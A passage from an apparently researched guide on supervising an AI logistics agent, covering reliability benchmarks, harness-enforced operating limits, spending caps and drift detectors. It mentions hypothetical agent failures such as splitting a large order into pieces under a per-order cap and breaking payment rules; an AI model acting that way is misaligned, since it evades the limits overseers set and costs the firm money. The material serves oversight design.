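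Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate these explanations. When Zhao compared such runs in METR's data, he found no evidence that the hazard rate falls within a task. For the five strongest models in an older set of results, the evidence suggested that it rises. In a newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The method also relies on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. These findings give the distributor no good reason to relax the checks on steps 11 and 12 just because the first ten went well.

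### Stricter requirements mean shorter tasks

METR publishes an agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The half-life model would have predicted an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The 50% horizon is almost five times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the 80% horizon is less than twice as long.

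One model's results are weak evidence for a trend, and over several years both horizons have doubled at about the same pace. By May 2026, METR had added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The 80% horizon had reached about 4 hours, according to the essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. The earlier estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 already had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

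A freight company would usually want a success rate above 80%, since at 80% an average of 24 of the 120 reroutes would still fail. But METR does not publish a 99% time horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

These horizons also come mainly from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks have clear instructions, and a program can usually score the result. A reroute depends on carriers who may not answer and on facts that change during the job. A 4-hour horizon on software tasks therefore does not mean that an agent can reliably complete a reroute, even one that takes a planner 30 minutes.

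Company data suggest that the difference could be large even within software and AI research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon for real work at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward. The comparison is not quite fair to METR, because its human times come from skilled people new to the task, and an insider might need as little as a tenth of the time.

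METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models were weaker when the work required judgment. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful. Deciding which supermarket should receive less stock after a port closure may be closer to that kind of task than to fixing a program.

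### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Two agents that each succeed 90% of the time can need very different supervision. If one always fails on shipments with customs holds, the distributor can send those to a planner from the start, but if the other fails at random, planners can't predict which shipments to check.

In the Princeton University study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference. They defined twelve metrics across four dimensions of reliability, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill.

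- Consistency is whether repeated runs of the same task end the same way, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost a similar amount.
- Robustness is how much accuracy the agent keeps when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words the same request differently.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates its successes from its failures.
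- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules, such as by charging the wrong amount, and how much harm follows.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because averaging over many harmless runs could hide a rare disaster.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where they could, the researchers turned off the randomness in the model's output. In further runs, they reworded instructions, altered data formats and injected tool faults.

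Reliability improved much less than accuracy over those 24 months, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. They chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models did break rules less often. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is relevant to logistics agents that pay carriers.

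Most models handled the injected tool faults well. These faults included timeouts and failed logins, which usually come with an error message, so the result does not contradict Kraishan's. But many models had trouble when the researchers only reworded a request.

The study's main finding depends partly on how it calculates its scores. For each task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes or five failures in five runs score 1, while three successes score 0.04. An agent therefore becomes more accurate but less consistent if it goes from always failing a task to solving it three times in five. Robustness to tool faults was already near its maximum for most models, so further improvement there could add little to the overall score. Slow growth in that score does not mean that the agents barely became more useful.

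Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They used two benchmarks, neither about freight, with one harness for each, and had a language model judge the safety violations. Turning off the randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The study is still good evidence that a distributor should not infer reliability from a rising accuracy score. The researchers argue that an agent with 90% success and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

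### Calibration and discrimination

Predictability matters most for handover because the planners have time to check only some of the agent's 400 daily decisions. It depends on calibration and discrimination, which are easy to confuse. Calibration is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, so that decisions marked 90% are right 90% of the time. Discrimination is whether the agent gives correct decisions higher confidence than wrong ones.

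Suppose the distributor compares two agents that each get 40 of their 400 daily decisions wrong. Agent A gives every decision 90% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, since 360 of the 400 are right, but its identical scores don't help the planners find the mistakes. Agent B gives its correct decisions 99% and its wrong ones 95%. It is badly calibrated, because none of the decisions marked 95% are right, but a planner who sorts the list by confidence will find all 40 mistakes at the bottom.

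AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Agent B scores 1, and Agent A scores 0.5, which is no better than chance. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination by averaging the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better. On that scale, both invented agents score 0.91, although only Agent B's confidence helps planners choose what to check. The overall reliability score uses this combined measure, so a distributor should ask for the discrimination score separately.

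In the Princeton tests, calibration was noticeably better in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A recent model may therefore estimate fairly well how many of its decisions are wrong but still be poor at identifying which ones.

The researchers asked each agent for its confidence after it had finished the task. The distributor would need a useful confidence score before the agent cancels the original truck.

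## Setting the limits of what the agent may do alone

The distributor can write operating limits in advance that determine whether the agent may cancel a truck. It cannot rely on the agent's own confidence for this, because some recent models are still poor at identifying which of their decisions are wrong. The harness should enforce the limits because it can block an order whatever the model writes, whereas a limit that appears only in the model's instructions works only when the model follows them.

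### Listing the assumed conditions

The first part of the limits lists the conditions the developers assumed when they built and tested the agent. For the product that sells 100 cases a day, this list might look like the following, with invented figures.

| Condition | The agent may act alone if |
|---|---|
| Demand | Sales are 40–160 cases in a day and 720–1,080 over nine days |
| Lead time | The supplier quotes 7–12 days |
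| Suppliers and carriers | The firm is on the approved list |
| Routes | The ports are open and on the approved list, with refrigeration all the way |
| Age of data | Stock figures are under 4 hours old, and port notices under 2 hours |

Both demand ranges extend three standard deviations on either side of the average. The nine-day range is used to detect steady rises that the daily range would miss. Sales of 130 cases a day would stay within the daily range, but over nine days they add up to 1,170 cases, 4.5 standard deviations above the expected 900.

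A figure's age should count from when it was measured, because a frozen terminal feed can deliver yesterday's position with today's download time.

When a condition fails, the agent should lose only the permissions that depend on it. If a port closes, for example, the agent needs approval only for bookings through that port. The harness should also refuse any type of action not on the list, so that unforeseen actions go to a planner.

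### The comparison with automated vehicles

Developers of automated vehicles call a list like this the operational design domain. It sets out the conditions in which the vehicle can drive itself, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. Outside those conditions, the vehicle has to hand over to a driver or stop safely. Logistics developers can likewise write down the conditions first and then test the system against them.

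The comparison with cars fails because a supply chain's conditions are harder to list and observe. Roads produce surprises too, but a car's cameras can detect most of what matters to it, such as rain or a closed lane. The distributor's agent cannot observe facts that are in other firms' records, such as a flood closing the only factory that makes its supplier's packaging, or a carrier passing a load to a subcontractor with a failing refrigeration unit.

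Timing also differs. A car can usually stop soon after it leaves its domain, but a port may close while a ship is at sea with a container the agent booked nine days earlier, when every condition held.

The distributor could use contracts to reveal some of the hidden conditions, by requiring its suppliers to announce a change of factory and its carriers to name their subcontractors. The law firm Foley & Lardner's article *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions* recommends that contracts also specify who checks the data and what happens when its quality falls below an agreed level.

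### Sorting actions into three levels

The second part of the limits covers the agent's actions. The distributor assigns each action to a level based on how much a mistake would cost, whether anyone could reverse it, and how long the decision can wait.

- **Act:** the agent carries out the action and logs it.
- **Act and report:** the agent carries out the action and adds it to a list that a planner reads while there is still time to reverse it.
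- **Ask first:** the agent prepares the action, and the harness holds it until a planner approves.

The distributor's table might contain these eight actions. The figures are again invented.

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Can someone reverse it? | Time available | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder a regular product, up to $5,000 | Surplus stock that may spoil | Yes, until 4 p.m. | Hours | Act |
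| Book the usual carrier at the contract price | $150 cancellation fee | Yes, until the day before | Hours | Act |
| Switch to another approved carrier | Up to $400 extra | Yes, for a fee | Hours | Act and report |
| Send a supermarket a new delivery time | Staff waiting for a truck | Only with a correction | Hours | Act and report |
| Reroute one container through an approved port | About $2,000 | Until the carrier loads it | Half a day | Act and report |
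| Cancel a truck with no replacement booked | Up to $40,000 of spoiled food | Not if the truck takes other work | Hours | Ask first |
| Book air freight | Several times the usual freight | Not after departure | Hours | Ask first |
| Buy from a new supplier | Unsafe or unsuitable food | Rarely | Days | Ask first |

The price of an action is a poor guide to whether the agent should take it alone. A supplier may accept changes to a $4,900 reorder until the afternoon, whereas cancelling a truck costs only $150 but could leave $40,000 of chilled food without transport.

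Foley & Lardner suggests thresholds for money, volume and routing changes, and its four hypothetical failures show why a spending limit alone is not enough. A spending limit could stop an agent from ordering too much stock because of duplicated demand data, or from paying for air freight because it mistakes a data lag for a late shipment. It would not stop an agent from cutting safety stock based on outdated supplier data, since the cut costs nothing at the time. It also might not stop an agent from sending temperature-sensitive goods around a bottleneck and through extreme temperatures, since the detour may add no cost. The distributor therefore also needs limits on routes and on changes to stock targets.

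The levels also depend on working hours. If a carrier allows free cancellation until 5 p.m. and the planner reads the report at 6 p.m., the planner can no longer cancel for free. If a container docks at 10 p.m., after the planners have gone home, nobody is there to approve an "ask first" action. For such cases, the distributor can approve a cheap holding action in advance, such as one night of refrigerated storage at the terminal.

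### Why a cap on each order is not enough

Suppose the agent may place any order up to $5,000 without approval. Twenty orders of $4,900 all pass, and together they commit the distributor to $98,000. This can happen if the supplier's replies get lost and the agent keeps reordering, or if the agent splits one large order into pieces within the limit.

A cumulative cap limits the total. With a cap of $15,000 per supplier per day, the harness allows three of these orders, worth $14,700, and blocks the fourth. But if the distributor has eight suppliers, the agent could still commit $117,600 in a day by placing three orders with each. A second cap, on the total across all suppliers, prevents this.

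A daily spending cap that resets at midnight leaves another loophole, because the agent could order $14,700 of goods at 11:50 p.m. and the same amount again at 12:10 a.m. The harness should total spending over the previous 24 hours instead of the calendar day.

Even then, the agent could order $14,700 a day from one supplier for nine days, a total of $132,300, before the first surplus delivery reached the warehouse. The distributor can prevent this by capping the total value of orders that have not yet arrived. If it normally buys $5,000 of stock a day from that supplier, about $45,000 of stock is on its way at any time, and a cap of $60,000 leaves room for a busy week.

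The harness should count an order when the agent sends it, without waiting for the supplier's reply. If several agents buy for the same company, they need a shared count. Caps on the number of actions also help. With a limit of five reroutes a day, the agent could not send 120 containers to the wrong port before anyone noticed.

Cumulative caps can delay urgent orders because the harness cannot identify them. If unnecessary orders use up the allowance in the morning, an important order in the afternoon has to wait for a planner. Heavy ordering in the week before a public holiday can have the same effect, even when the agent makes no errors. A planner should be able to raise the cap for a particular supplier and date, and the old cap should return automatically afterwards.

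### Narrow limits and wide ones

Mercury, which ships temperature-controlled medical devices and biological samples, has "really limited" its AI tools, its chief executive, Josh Medow, told TechTarget. The first version of its internal chatbot failed because it used outdated files that contradicted newer ones. Medow disconnected the chatbot from the company's wider data and rebuilt its training set from verified, current documents. He says it became reliable only after those changes.

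He does not expect to let AI work alone on problems that involve many parties. If a flight from Boston to London is late, for instance, someone may have to find another carrier, weigh the customer's options, update the customs broker and tell the recipient.

Mercury's chatbot answers coordinators' questions, so its success is better evidence for restricting an agent's data than for restricting its actions. The evidence is also one executive's account, without error rates. But a simple calculation supports his view that actions should be restricted too. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it makes no error in 96% of reroutes when it does only the first four steps and then passes a draft to a planner, compared with 89% when it does all 12 steps.

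The planner then has to do the other eight steps. Narrow limits also cause many false alarms, which send people cases that the agent would have handled correctly. If the distributor sells 200 products and their daily sales follow a normal distribution, ordinary variation will push a product's sales outside a demand range of three standard deviations about once every two days. With a range of two standard deviations, this will happen about nine times a day.

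If a planner needs ten minutes per case, limits that send 15% of the agent's 400 daily decisions to people will take up 10 of the two planners' 16 working hours each day. Limits that send 5% will take up a little over three. When the port closes, the 120 reroutes alone would need 20 hours, so very narrow limits can leave the planners with no spare time when they need it most.

Supporters of wider limits also point to competition. Gael De Martelaere, chief procurement officer at the chemicals manufacturer Hexion, told TechTarget that if a business waits until AI is fully vetted, "somebody else is way ahead of you". In the same article, David Vallejo of SAP said companies can let many lower-impact decisions run without people. But even as a seller, he said businesses want human approval when a decision involves several companies and affects promises to customers.

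The disagreement is therefore mostly limited to the actions in the middle of the distributor's table. A sensible policy is to start with narrow limits and widen them one action at a time, using the planners' decisions as evidence. If planners approve 60 carrier switches in a row and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 5%. They would need about 300 clean cases to be reasonably sure that it was below 1%, and they would have to review each one carefully. Because all those cases would come from ordinary days, they would not justify widening the limits for a port closure.

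### Who has to honour an unintended order

If the agent orders 5,000 cases instead of 500, the order will probably count as the distributor's own. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2024) takes this approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can adopt as legislation. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute the system's actions. Without such an agreement, an action belongs to whoever used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

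UNCITRAL's guide to the law distinguishes attribution, which determines whose order it was, from liability, which other laws decide. The guide starts from the principle that a business using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of what the system produces.

Under an optional exception in Article 8, the supplier cannot rely on the order if the distributor could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the distributor did not expect it. An order for 5,000 cases might qualify if the supplier had received orders of about 500 for years. Twenty orders of $4,900 probably would not, especially if they went to several suppliers who each saw an ordinary purchase. The distributor's own records could also weaken its case if they show it knew that its agent sometimes ordered twice, since it would then have difficulty arguing that a duplicate was unexpected.

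A model law has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL's (2026) status overview of 1 September has no column for this model law, so it lists no enactments. In the meantime, companies can put similar rules in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft terms for this, but the European Law Institute had not approved them as of May 2026.

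One of their options defines an unexpected outcome as any action outside the parameters in the contract. If the distributor and its supplier wrote the $15,000 daily cap into their agreement, the distributor would not have to honour the fourth $4,900 order. Some versions require the distributor to notify the supplier promptly, and under one of them, a distributor that carries on without doing so could lose its right to refuse the goods. The terms would also require the distributor to set its software to match the contract. The supplier takes on some risk, but it knows the cap and can query the fourth order itself.

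Forty-nine US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. West Virginia's version (West Virginia Code, *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*) lets two companies' electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing.

The Act lets people cancel some mistakes, but this would rarely help the distributor. Under West Virginia Code's *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error*, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can avoid its effect if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. A shopper who types 50 instead of 5 might qualify, but a company whose own agent orders too much has to rely on its contract and the general law of mistake. Under another rule, if two companies agree on a procedure for catching errors and only one follows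 it, that company can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it. This rule concerns errors in transmission, however, so it probably would not cover an order that arrived exactly as the agent sent it.

The distributor may not recover much from the agent's vendor either. Foley & Lardner notes that standard contracts usually limit the vendor's liability to the fees paid, often one year's subscription, and exclude consequential losses. If a year's subscription costs $30,000, the distributor would bear at least $68,000 of a $98,000 mistake.

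### Whether EU law requires human oversight

UNCITRAL's model law does not require anyone to supervise an automated system. The European Union's AI Act does, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, and an agent that orders stock and books freight is probably not one.

The European Commission says AI can fall into that category in two ways. It can be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one. It can also have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists Annex III's eight areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

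Critical infrastructure, the area that sounds closest to logistics, includes only systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, according to Cuatrecasas's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. Functions that merely optimise, such as choosing a cheaper route for yoghurt, do not count. This reading rests on a draft that was open for comment until 23 June 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

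The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The distributor could still come under the Act if it gave the agent other work. Annex III includes systems that assign tasks according to workers' behaviour or monitor their performance. If the agent allocated delivery shifts based on drivers' past punctuality, the oversight duty would probably apply from December 2027. The system would still be high-risk even if a planner approved every shift, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose.

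## Detecting unfamiliar conditions

The harness can enforce an operating limit only if it can detect when a condition has failed. Some conditions are easy to check, such as whether a port notice is less than two hours old. A rise in demand, though, may take more than a week to distinguish from ordinary variation. The distributor should start with the simplest checks, which can run on every decision, and add more complicated detectors for the problems those checks miss.

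### Range, freshness and reconciliation

A range check compares a value with fixed limits. It catches a 31-day transit time on a nine-day route, and some unit errors. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of software that assumes Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. In a chilled truck, a safe 5°C would then appear as 41°C, far outside the normal range. But a range check would miss a faulty stock feed that reports 700 cases when the warehouse holds 500, because 700 is within the limits.

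A freshness check catches the frozen terminal feed, unless a program along the way replaces the time of measurement with its own.

A reconciliation check compares records that should agree. If the warehouse held 510 cases last night, received 100 and shipped 110, it should now hold 500. A feed that reports 700 leaves 200 cases unexplained. The distributor has to allow a small difference for damaged goods and late scans, and the check misses an error if both records copy it from the same source.

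Checks that a status is valid, recent and consistent across systems can miss a port closure, because a container marked "arrived at port" can pass all three. A distributor can detect the closure by monitoring for missing departures. Suppose one of its containers leaves the port every hour on average, at random times. The chance of six hours without a departure is about 0.25% (e⁻⁶), so a gap that long should trigger an alarm even if every record looks normal.

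### Running forecast error

A lasting change in demand shows up as a series of forecast errors in the same direction. The simplest monitor keeps a running average of the errors, with more weight on recent days, and divides it by the typical size of an error. The result stays near zero while the errors cancel out and approaches 1 when nearly all of them point the same way.

An alarm based on the running average of forecast errors works less well when the forecast itself adapts. Suppose demand jumps from 100 to 120 cases and the forecast moves 30% of the way towards actual sales each day. Without random variation, the errors would be 20, 14, 9.8 and 6.9 cases. They shrink so quickly that the running average may never reach its alarm level, or may soon fall back below it, but the total of the errors approaches 67 cases and stays there.

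Gardner (1985), in *CUSUM vs Smoothed-Error Forecast Monitoring Schemes*, tested a running total of forecast errors (CUSUM) and a running average of them (smoothed error) on 1,000 simulated demand series, with alarm levels set to give one false alarm every 100 periods. In one setting, the forecast gave 30% weight to the newest demand figure and the running average gave 10% weight to the newest error. The running total then detected a rise in demand of one standard deviation in 8.1 periods on average, compared with 40.6 for the running average. Both detected a rise of three standard deviations in less than 2.5 periods on average.

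Gardner recommended monitoring the total error for fast-selling or expensive products and the running average for slow, cheap ones, where a small change may not be worth investigating. Most chilled food belongs in the first group. People have to reset both monitors after freak errors, and the total probably needs resetting more often because those errors never drop out of it.

### CUSUM tests

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test adds up deviations from expected demand but subtracts an allowance each day, so that ordinary variation does not build up. For the distributor's product, with an allowance of 10 cases, the sum is:

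new sum = max(0, old sum + today's sales − 100 − 10)

The allowance is half of the 20-case rise the distributor wants to detect. An alarm goes off when the sum passes a threshold of 100. A second sum tracks falls in demand in the same way.

Suppose average demand rises to 120, and sales over the next ten days are 118, 127, 95, 131, 124, 109, 138, 122, 116 and 130. The sum runs 8, 25, 10, 31, 45, 44, 72, 84 and 90, then reaches 110 on day ten and sets off the alarm. Each day's sales stay within the 40–160 range in the operating limits, and sales for the first nine days total 1,080 cases, just within the nine-day range.

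The sum also gives an estimate of the new demand. Over ten days, demand exceeded 100 cases plus the allowance of 10 by an average of 11 cases a day, so average demand is now about 121 cases a day.

The distributor uses an allowance of half a standard deviation and a threshold of five standard deviations. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average detection times for these settings and for a simple alarm that triggers on any day when the value is more than three standard deviations from the mean.

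| Average demand | CUSUM | Three-standard-deviation limit |
|---|---|---|
| Still 100 (false alarm) | 465 days | 370 days |
| Rises to 110 | 38 days | 155 days |
| Rises to 120 | 10.4 days | 43.9 days |
| Rises to 160 | 2.6 days | 2.0 days |

The CUSUM is much faster for small changes and slightly slower for large ones, so the distributor should run both.

Even so, the ten days before the alarm are longer than the nine-day lead time. If the agent keeps ordering 100 cases a day after demand rises to 120, stock falls by about 200 cases before the alarm and by another 180 before an extra order can arrive. A jump to 160 sets off the alarm in two to three days, but stock then falls by another 540 cases during the nine-day wait.

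Lowering the threshold to 80 would cut the delay before the alarm for a rise to 120 only from about 10.4 days to 8.4, and across 200 products it would raise false alarms from about three a week to about eight. After a planner corrects a forecast, it is better to restart the sums at 50 instead of zero, in case the correction was wrong. This cuts the average delay for a 20-case rise to 6.4 days and shortens the time between false alarms only from 465 days to 430.

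These times assume that sales follow a bell curve, that one day does not influence the next, and that the distributor knows the true mean. Real supermarket orders vary with weekdays and promotions, so the test should subtract the sales expected for that day. It should not subtract a forecast that updates daily. If the forecast closes 30% of the gap each day, then without random variation the sum would peak at 14 cases, far below the threshold. *The Use of Cumulative Sum (Cusum) Techniques*, a paper on sales forecasting, describes one CUSUM that detects a change in fairly steady demand and another that detects when the forecasting system is no longer adequate, for use where demand changes often.

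### Prediction intervals

A prediction interval gives a range that should contain the next value with a stated probability. Conformal prediction is a way to calculate one without assuming that forecast errors follow a bell curve. The distributor takes its last 99 forecast errors, ignores their signs and sorts them from smallest to largest. The 90th becomes the margin on either side of the next forecast.

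If the new error comes from the same conditions as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th. The guarantee depends on this assumption, which statisticians call exchangeability. It also applies only on average, so an interval that holds on 90% of all days might hold on 95% of ordinary days and a much smaller share of public holidays.

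For the distributor's product, the margin would be about 33 cases, which gives a range of 67 to 133. If average demand rose to 120, demand would fall within that range on only 74% of days, and if it rose to 160, on only 9%. The 90% guarantee fails because the new errors no longer resemble the old ones.

The failures can serve as a warning. A single miss means little, because one day in ten falls outside the range anyway, which makes 20 misses a day across 200 products. Several misses in a row for the same product are much better evidence that conditions have changed. Some versions of conformal prediction widen the range after each miss to restore the long-run success rate. This can hide the change from anyone who only counts misses, so the distributor would also have to watch the width of the range.

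### Disagreement and stated confidence

Another approach is to run several models on the same input and raise an alarm when their predictions differ. Five forecasting models trained on different samples of the distributor's history would probably make similar predictions for an ordinary Tuesday, but their predictions for a supermarket's first week as a customer might range from 90 to 210 cases. However, models trained on the same history can share its gaps, so their predictions may be similar even when they are all wrong.

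Each extra model also adds computing time. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared fifteen detectors on agents trained by trial and error on simple games and simulated robot control. Their detector, which uses two small models to check whether each step looks normal, beat an established detector based on a group of models and ran about 130 times faster.

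The agent's stated confidence takes even less work to obtain, since the harness only has to prompt for it. But the Princeton reliability tests showed that recent models don't always give lower confidence to the decisions they get wrong. Confidence also cannot reflect facts that never reach the agent. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) flew a drone through obstacles while a fan blew wind at it. The drone's control program received only depth images, which do not show wind, so the researchers concluded that no detector relying on the program's output alone could notice the disturbance. Similarly, an agent cannot detect that a port has closed if its only source still shows "arrived at port".

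The agent's written diagnosis may be more useful than its confidence score. In the *STOCKTAKE* simulation, language models identified most of the hidden supply problems, though they often placed poor orders afterwards.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose 4 of the agent's 400 daily decisions involve unfamiliar conditions. A detector that catches 80% of these finds about 3. If it also flags 5% of the other 396 decisions, it raises about 20 false alarms. The planners then receive about 23 alarms a day, of which about one in seven is real.

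The 5% false-alarm rate applies to almost a hundred times as many decisions as the 80% detection rate, so even this seemingly low rate can produce many false alarms. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers specify a false-alarm rate at a given detection rate instead of asking for a "robust" detector. This gives developers a measurable target, but the planners' workload also depends on how common unfamiliar conditions are.

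| Day and detector | Real alarms | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 80% caught, 5% false | 3.2 | 19.8 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary day, 80% caught, 1% false | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary day, 95% caught, 12.8% false | 3.8 | 50.7 | 0.2 |
| Port closure, 120 unfamiliar cases, 80% caught, 5% false | 96 | 14 | 24 |

Mittag and colleagues found that the lowest false-alarm rate among fifteen detectors was 12.8% when each had to catch 95% of the anomalous steps. This figure comes from games and simulated robots and is not an estimate for freight, but it suggests that requiring near-perfect detection can overwhelm planners with false alarms.

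On the day of the port closure, 87% of the same detector's alarms are correct. After weeks of ordinary days when six in seven alarms were false, planners may dismiss these too. How many alarms two people can handle is partly a staffing question, but the distributor can first reduce the number of alarms.

One way to reduce false alarms is to run a second check on every alarm before it reaches a planner. If the check removes 80% of the false alarms and wrongly removes 10% of the real ones, the 23 alarms fall to about 7, of which 3 are real. The second check has to use different information from the first, such as warehouse scans instead of the carrier's feed.

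The distributor also has to measure its false alarms properly. In Mittag and colleagues' tests, eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to find faults in fault-free runs, because their scores drifted during the run and the usual method compared late scores with early ones. The researchers removed this effect by comparing each score with one from the same point in a fault-free run. Similarly, the distributor should compare the Friday before Christmas with the same Friday in earlier years, not with a Tuesday in October.

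### Changes that make the decision worse

Many false alarms come from real changes that don't matter to the decision being checked. Suppose shops start buying 30 more cases of strawberry yoghurt a day and 30 fewer of lemon. A test for any change in sales will correctly flag this. The agent has to change its orders for both products, but the truck it booked is still right because the load is the same size. An alarm on the truck booking would waste a planner's time.

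Farid and colleagues built a detector that reacts only when performance gets worse. Their training method gave a statistical upper limit on the control program's average penalty under training conditions. For the drone, the penalty measured how close it came to obstacles. If the average penalty over n new trials exceeds the limit by d, the chance of a result that bad without a real deterioration is at most e^(−2nd²). The limit itself held with 99% confidence.

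If the distributor had such a limit of 10% on failed reroutes and 5 of the next 10 failed, the formula would give 4.1%, which is low enough to raise an alarm at the usual 5% level. With 4 failures it would give 16.5%, which is too high.

In one simulated test, the drone faced a new arrangement of obstacles that was no harder than those in its training. The new detectors flagged only 0.1% of the test sets, while two common detectors that estimate the network's confidence from its output scores flagged 98.6% and 100%. The new method also flagged the strongest wind in tests on the real drone, although the drone's program received no wind measurements.

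The disadvantage is that the detector can react only after the damage is done. The drone had to fly badly first, and the distributor would need five failed reroutes. The detector can also miss a real deterioration, as it did when ten flights of the physical drone through narrower gaps produced too little evidence for an alarm. The researchers suggest using predicted costs instead, which would not require failures first, but leave that to future work.

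Cost alone can mislead in other ways. If every carrier adds the same fuel surcharge, each shipment costs more but the usual carrier is still the best choice. If a new ferry route opens, costs may stay the same although a much better option now exists.

Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, propose RADAR, a test that handles both cases. It estimates how much worse the existing decision is than the best one available under current conditions, and raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a tolerance the company chooses. It first infers from the existing decision how the company weighed competing aims, such as avoiding shortages and avoiding surplus. It then uses half of the recent data to find a new decision and compares the two decisions on the other half. Without this split, the new decision would look better than it is, because it would be tested on the same data used to find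 it.

One test of RADAR simulated a retailer that had to divide its capacity among clothing, footwear and accessories before it knew the demand. In the harmless case, customers bought different kinds of clothing, but each of the three groups kept its share of sales. At the largest change reported, a general test for change raised an alarm in all 50 trials and RADAR in 6%. In one harmful case, the best division changed but the cost of keeping the old one barely did. RADAR caught this in 68% of trials and a monitor of cost alone in 4%. The general test caught about as many as RADAR, so RADAR's main advantage over it was ignoring the harmless change.

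Zheng and colleagues also applied RADAR to past records of Atlanta's police zones, which the city set in 2011 and redrew in March 2019. A general change detector raised an alarm at every check, while RADAR raised its first in June 2016. The 2019 plan cut the imbalance in workload by 43%. That reduction supports RADAR's alarm, but this is a single case studied afterwards, and nobody knows when a perfect detector would have raised an alarm.

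The method suits standing decisions, such as stock targets or each carrier's share of freight. It requires a reasonable model of the company's goals and enough new data to compare decisions. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the old decision is still good, because the data may be too sparse to tell. Counting missing departures is a faster way to detect that a port closed this morning.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

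An alarm shows the distributor that something has changed but usually not why. Suppose the order feed shows 300 cases of a product that normally sells 100. The feed may have counted every order three times, customers may really want 300 cases, or someone may have forged an order for 200.

Hodge and colleagues describe a similar distinction for learning agents. A sensory shift changes what the agent observes but not how its environment works, while a semantic shift changes the environment itself. They also list cyber-attacks among the reasons an autonomous system's behaviour may change. Forged data may look like either kind of shift, but an attacker has chosen the values to pass the checks.

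| Cause | What other records show | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Broken feed | Repeated order numbers, old timestamps, or the same fault in unrelated products | Stop using the feed, switch to another source, and recheck decisions made since the last good reading |
| Changed world | Customers, carriers or warehouse scans confirm the new value | Keep the data, and revise the forecast or plan |
| Forged data | The supposed sender knows nothing about the message, or it asks for a new address or bank account | Hold the action, keep the message, block the sender and check earlier messages from the same source |

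The harness should first check for repeated order numbers and old timestamps, because this takes seconds. If the feed seems sound, a planner can call the customer. She should use the phone number already on file, because a forger can put a false one in the message.

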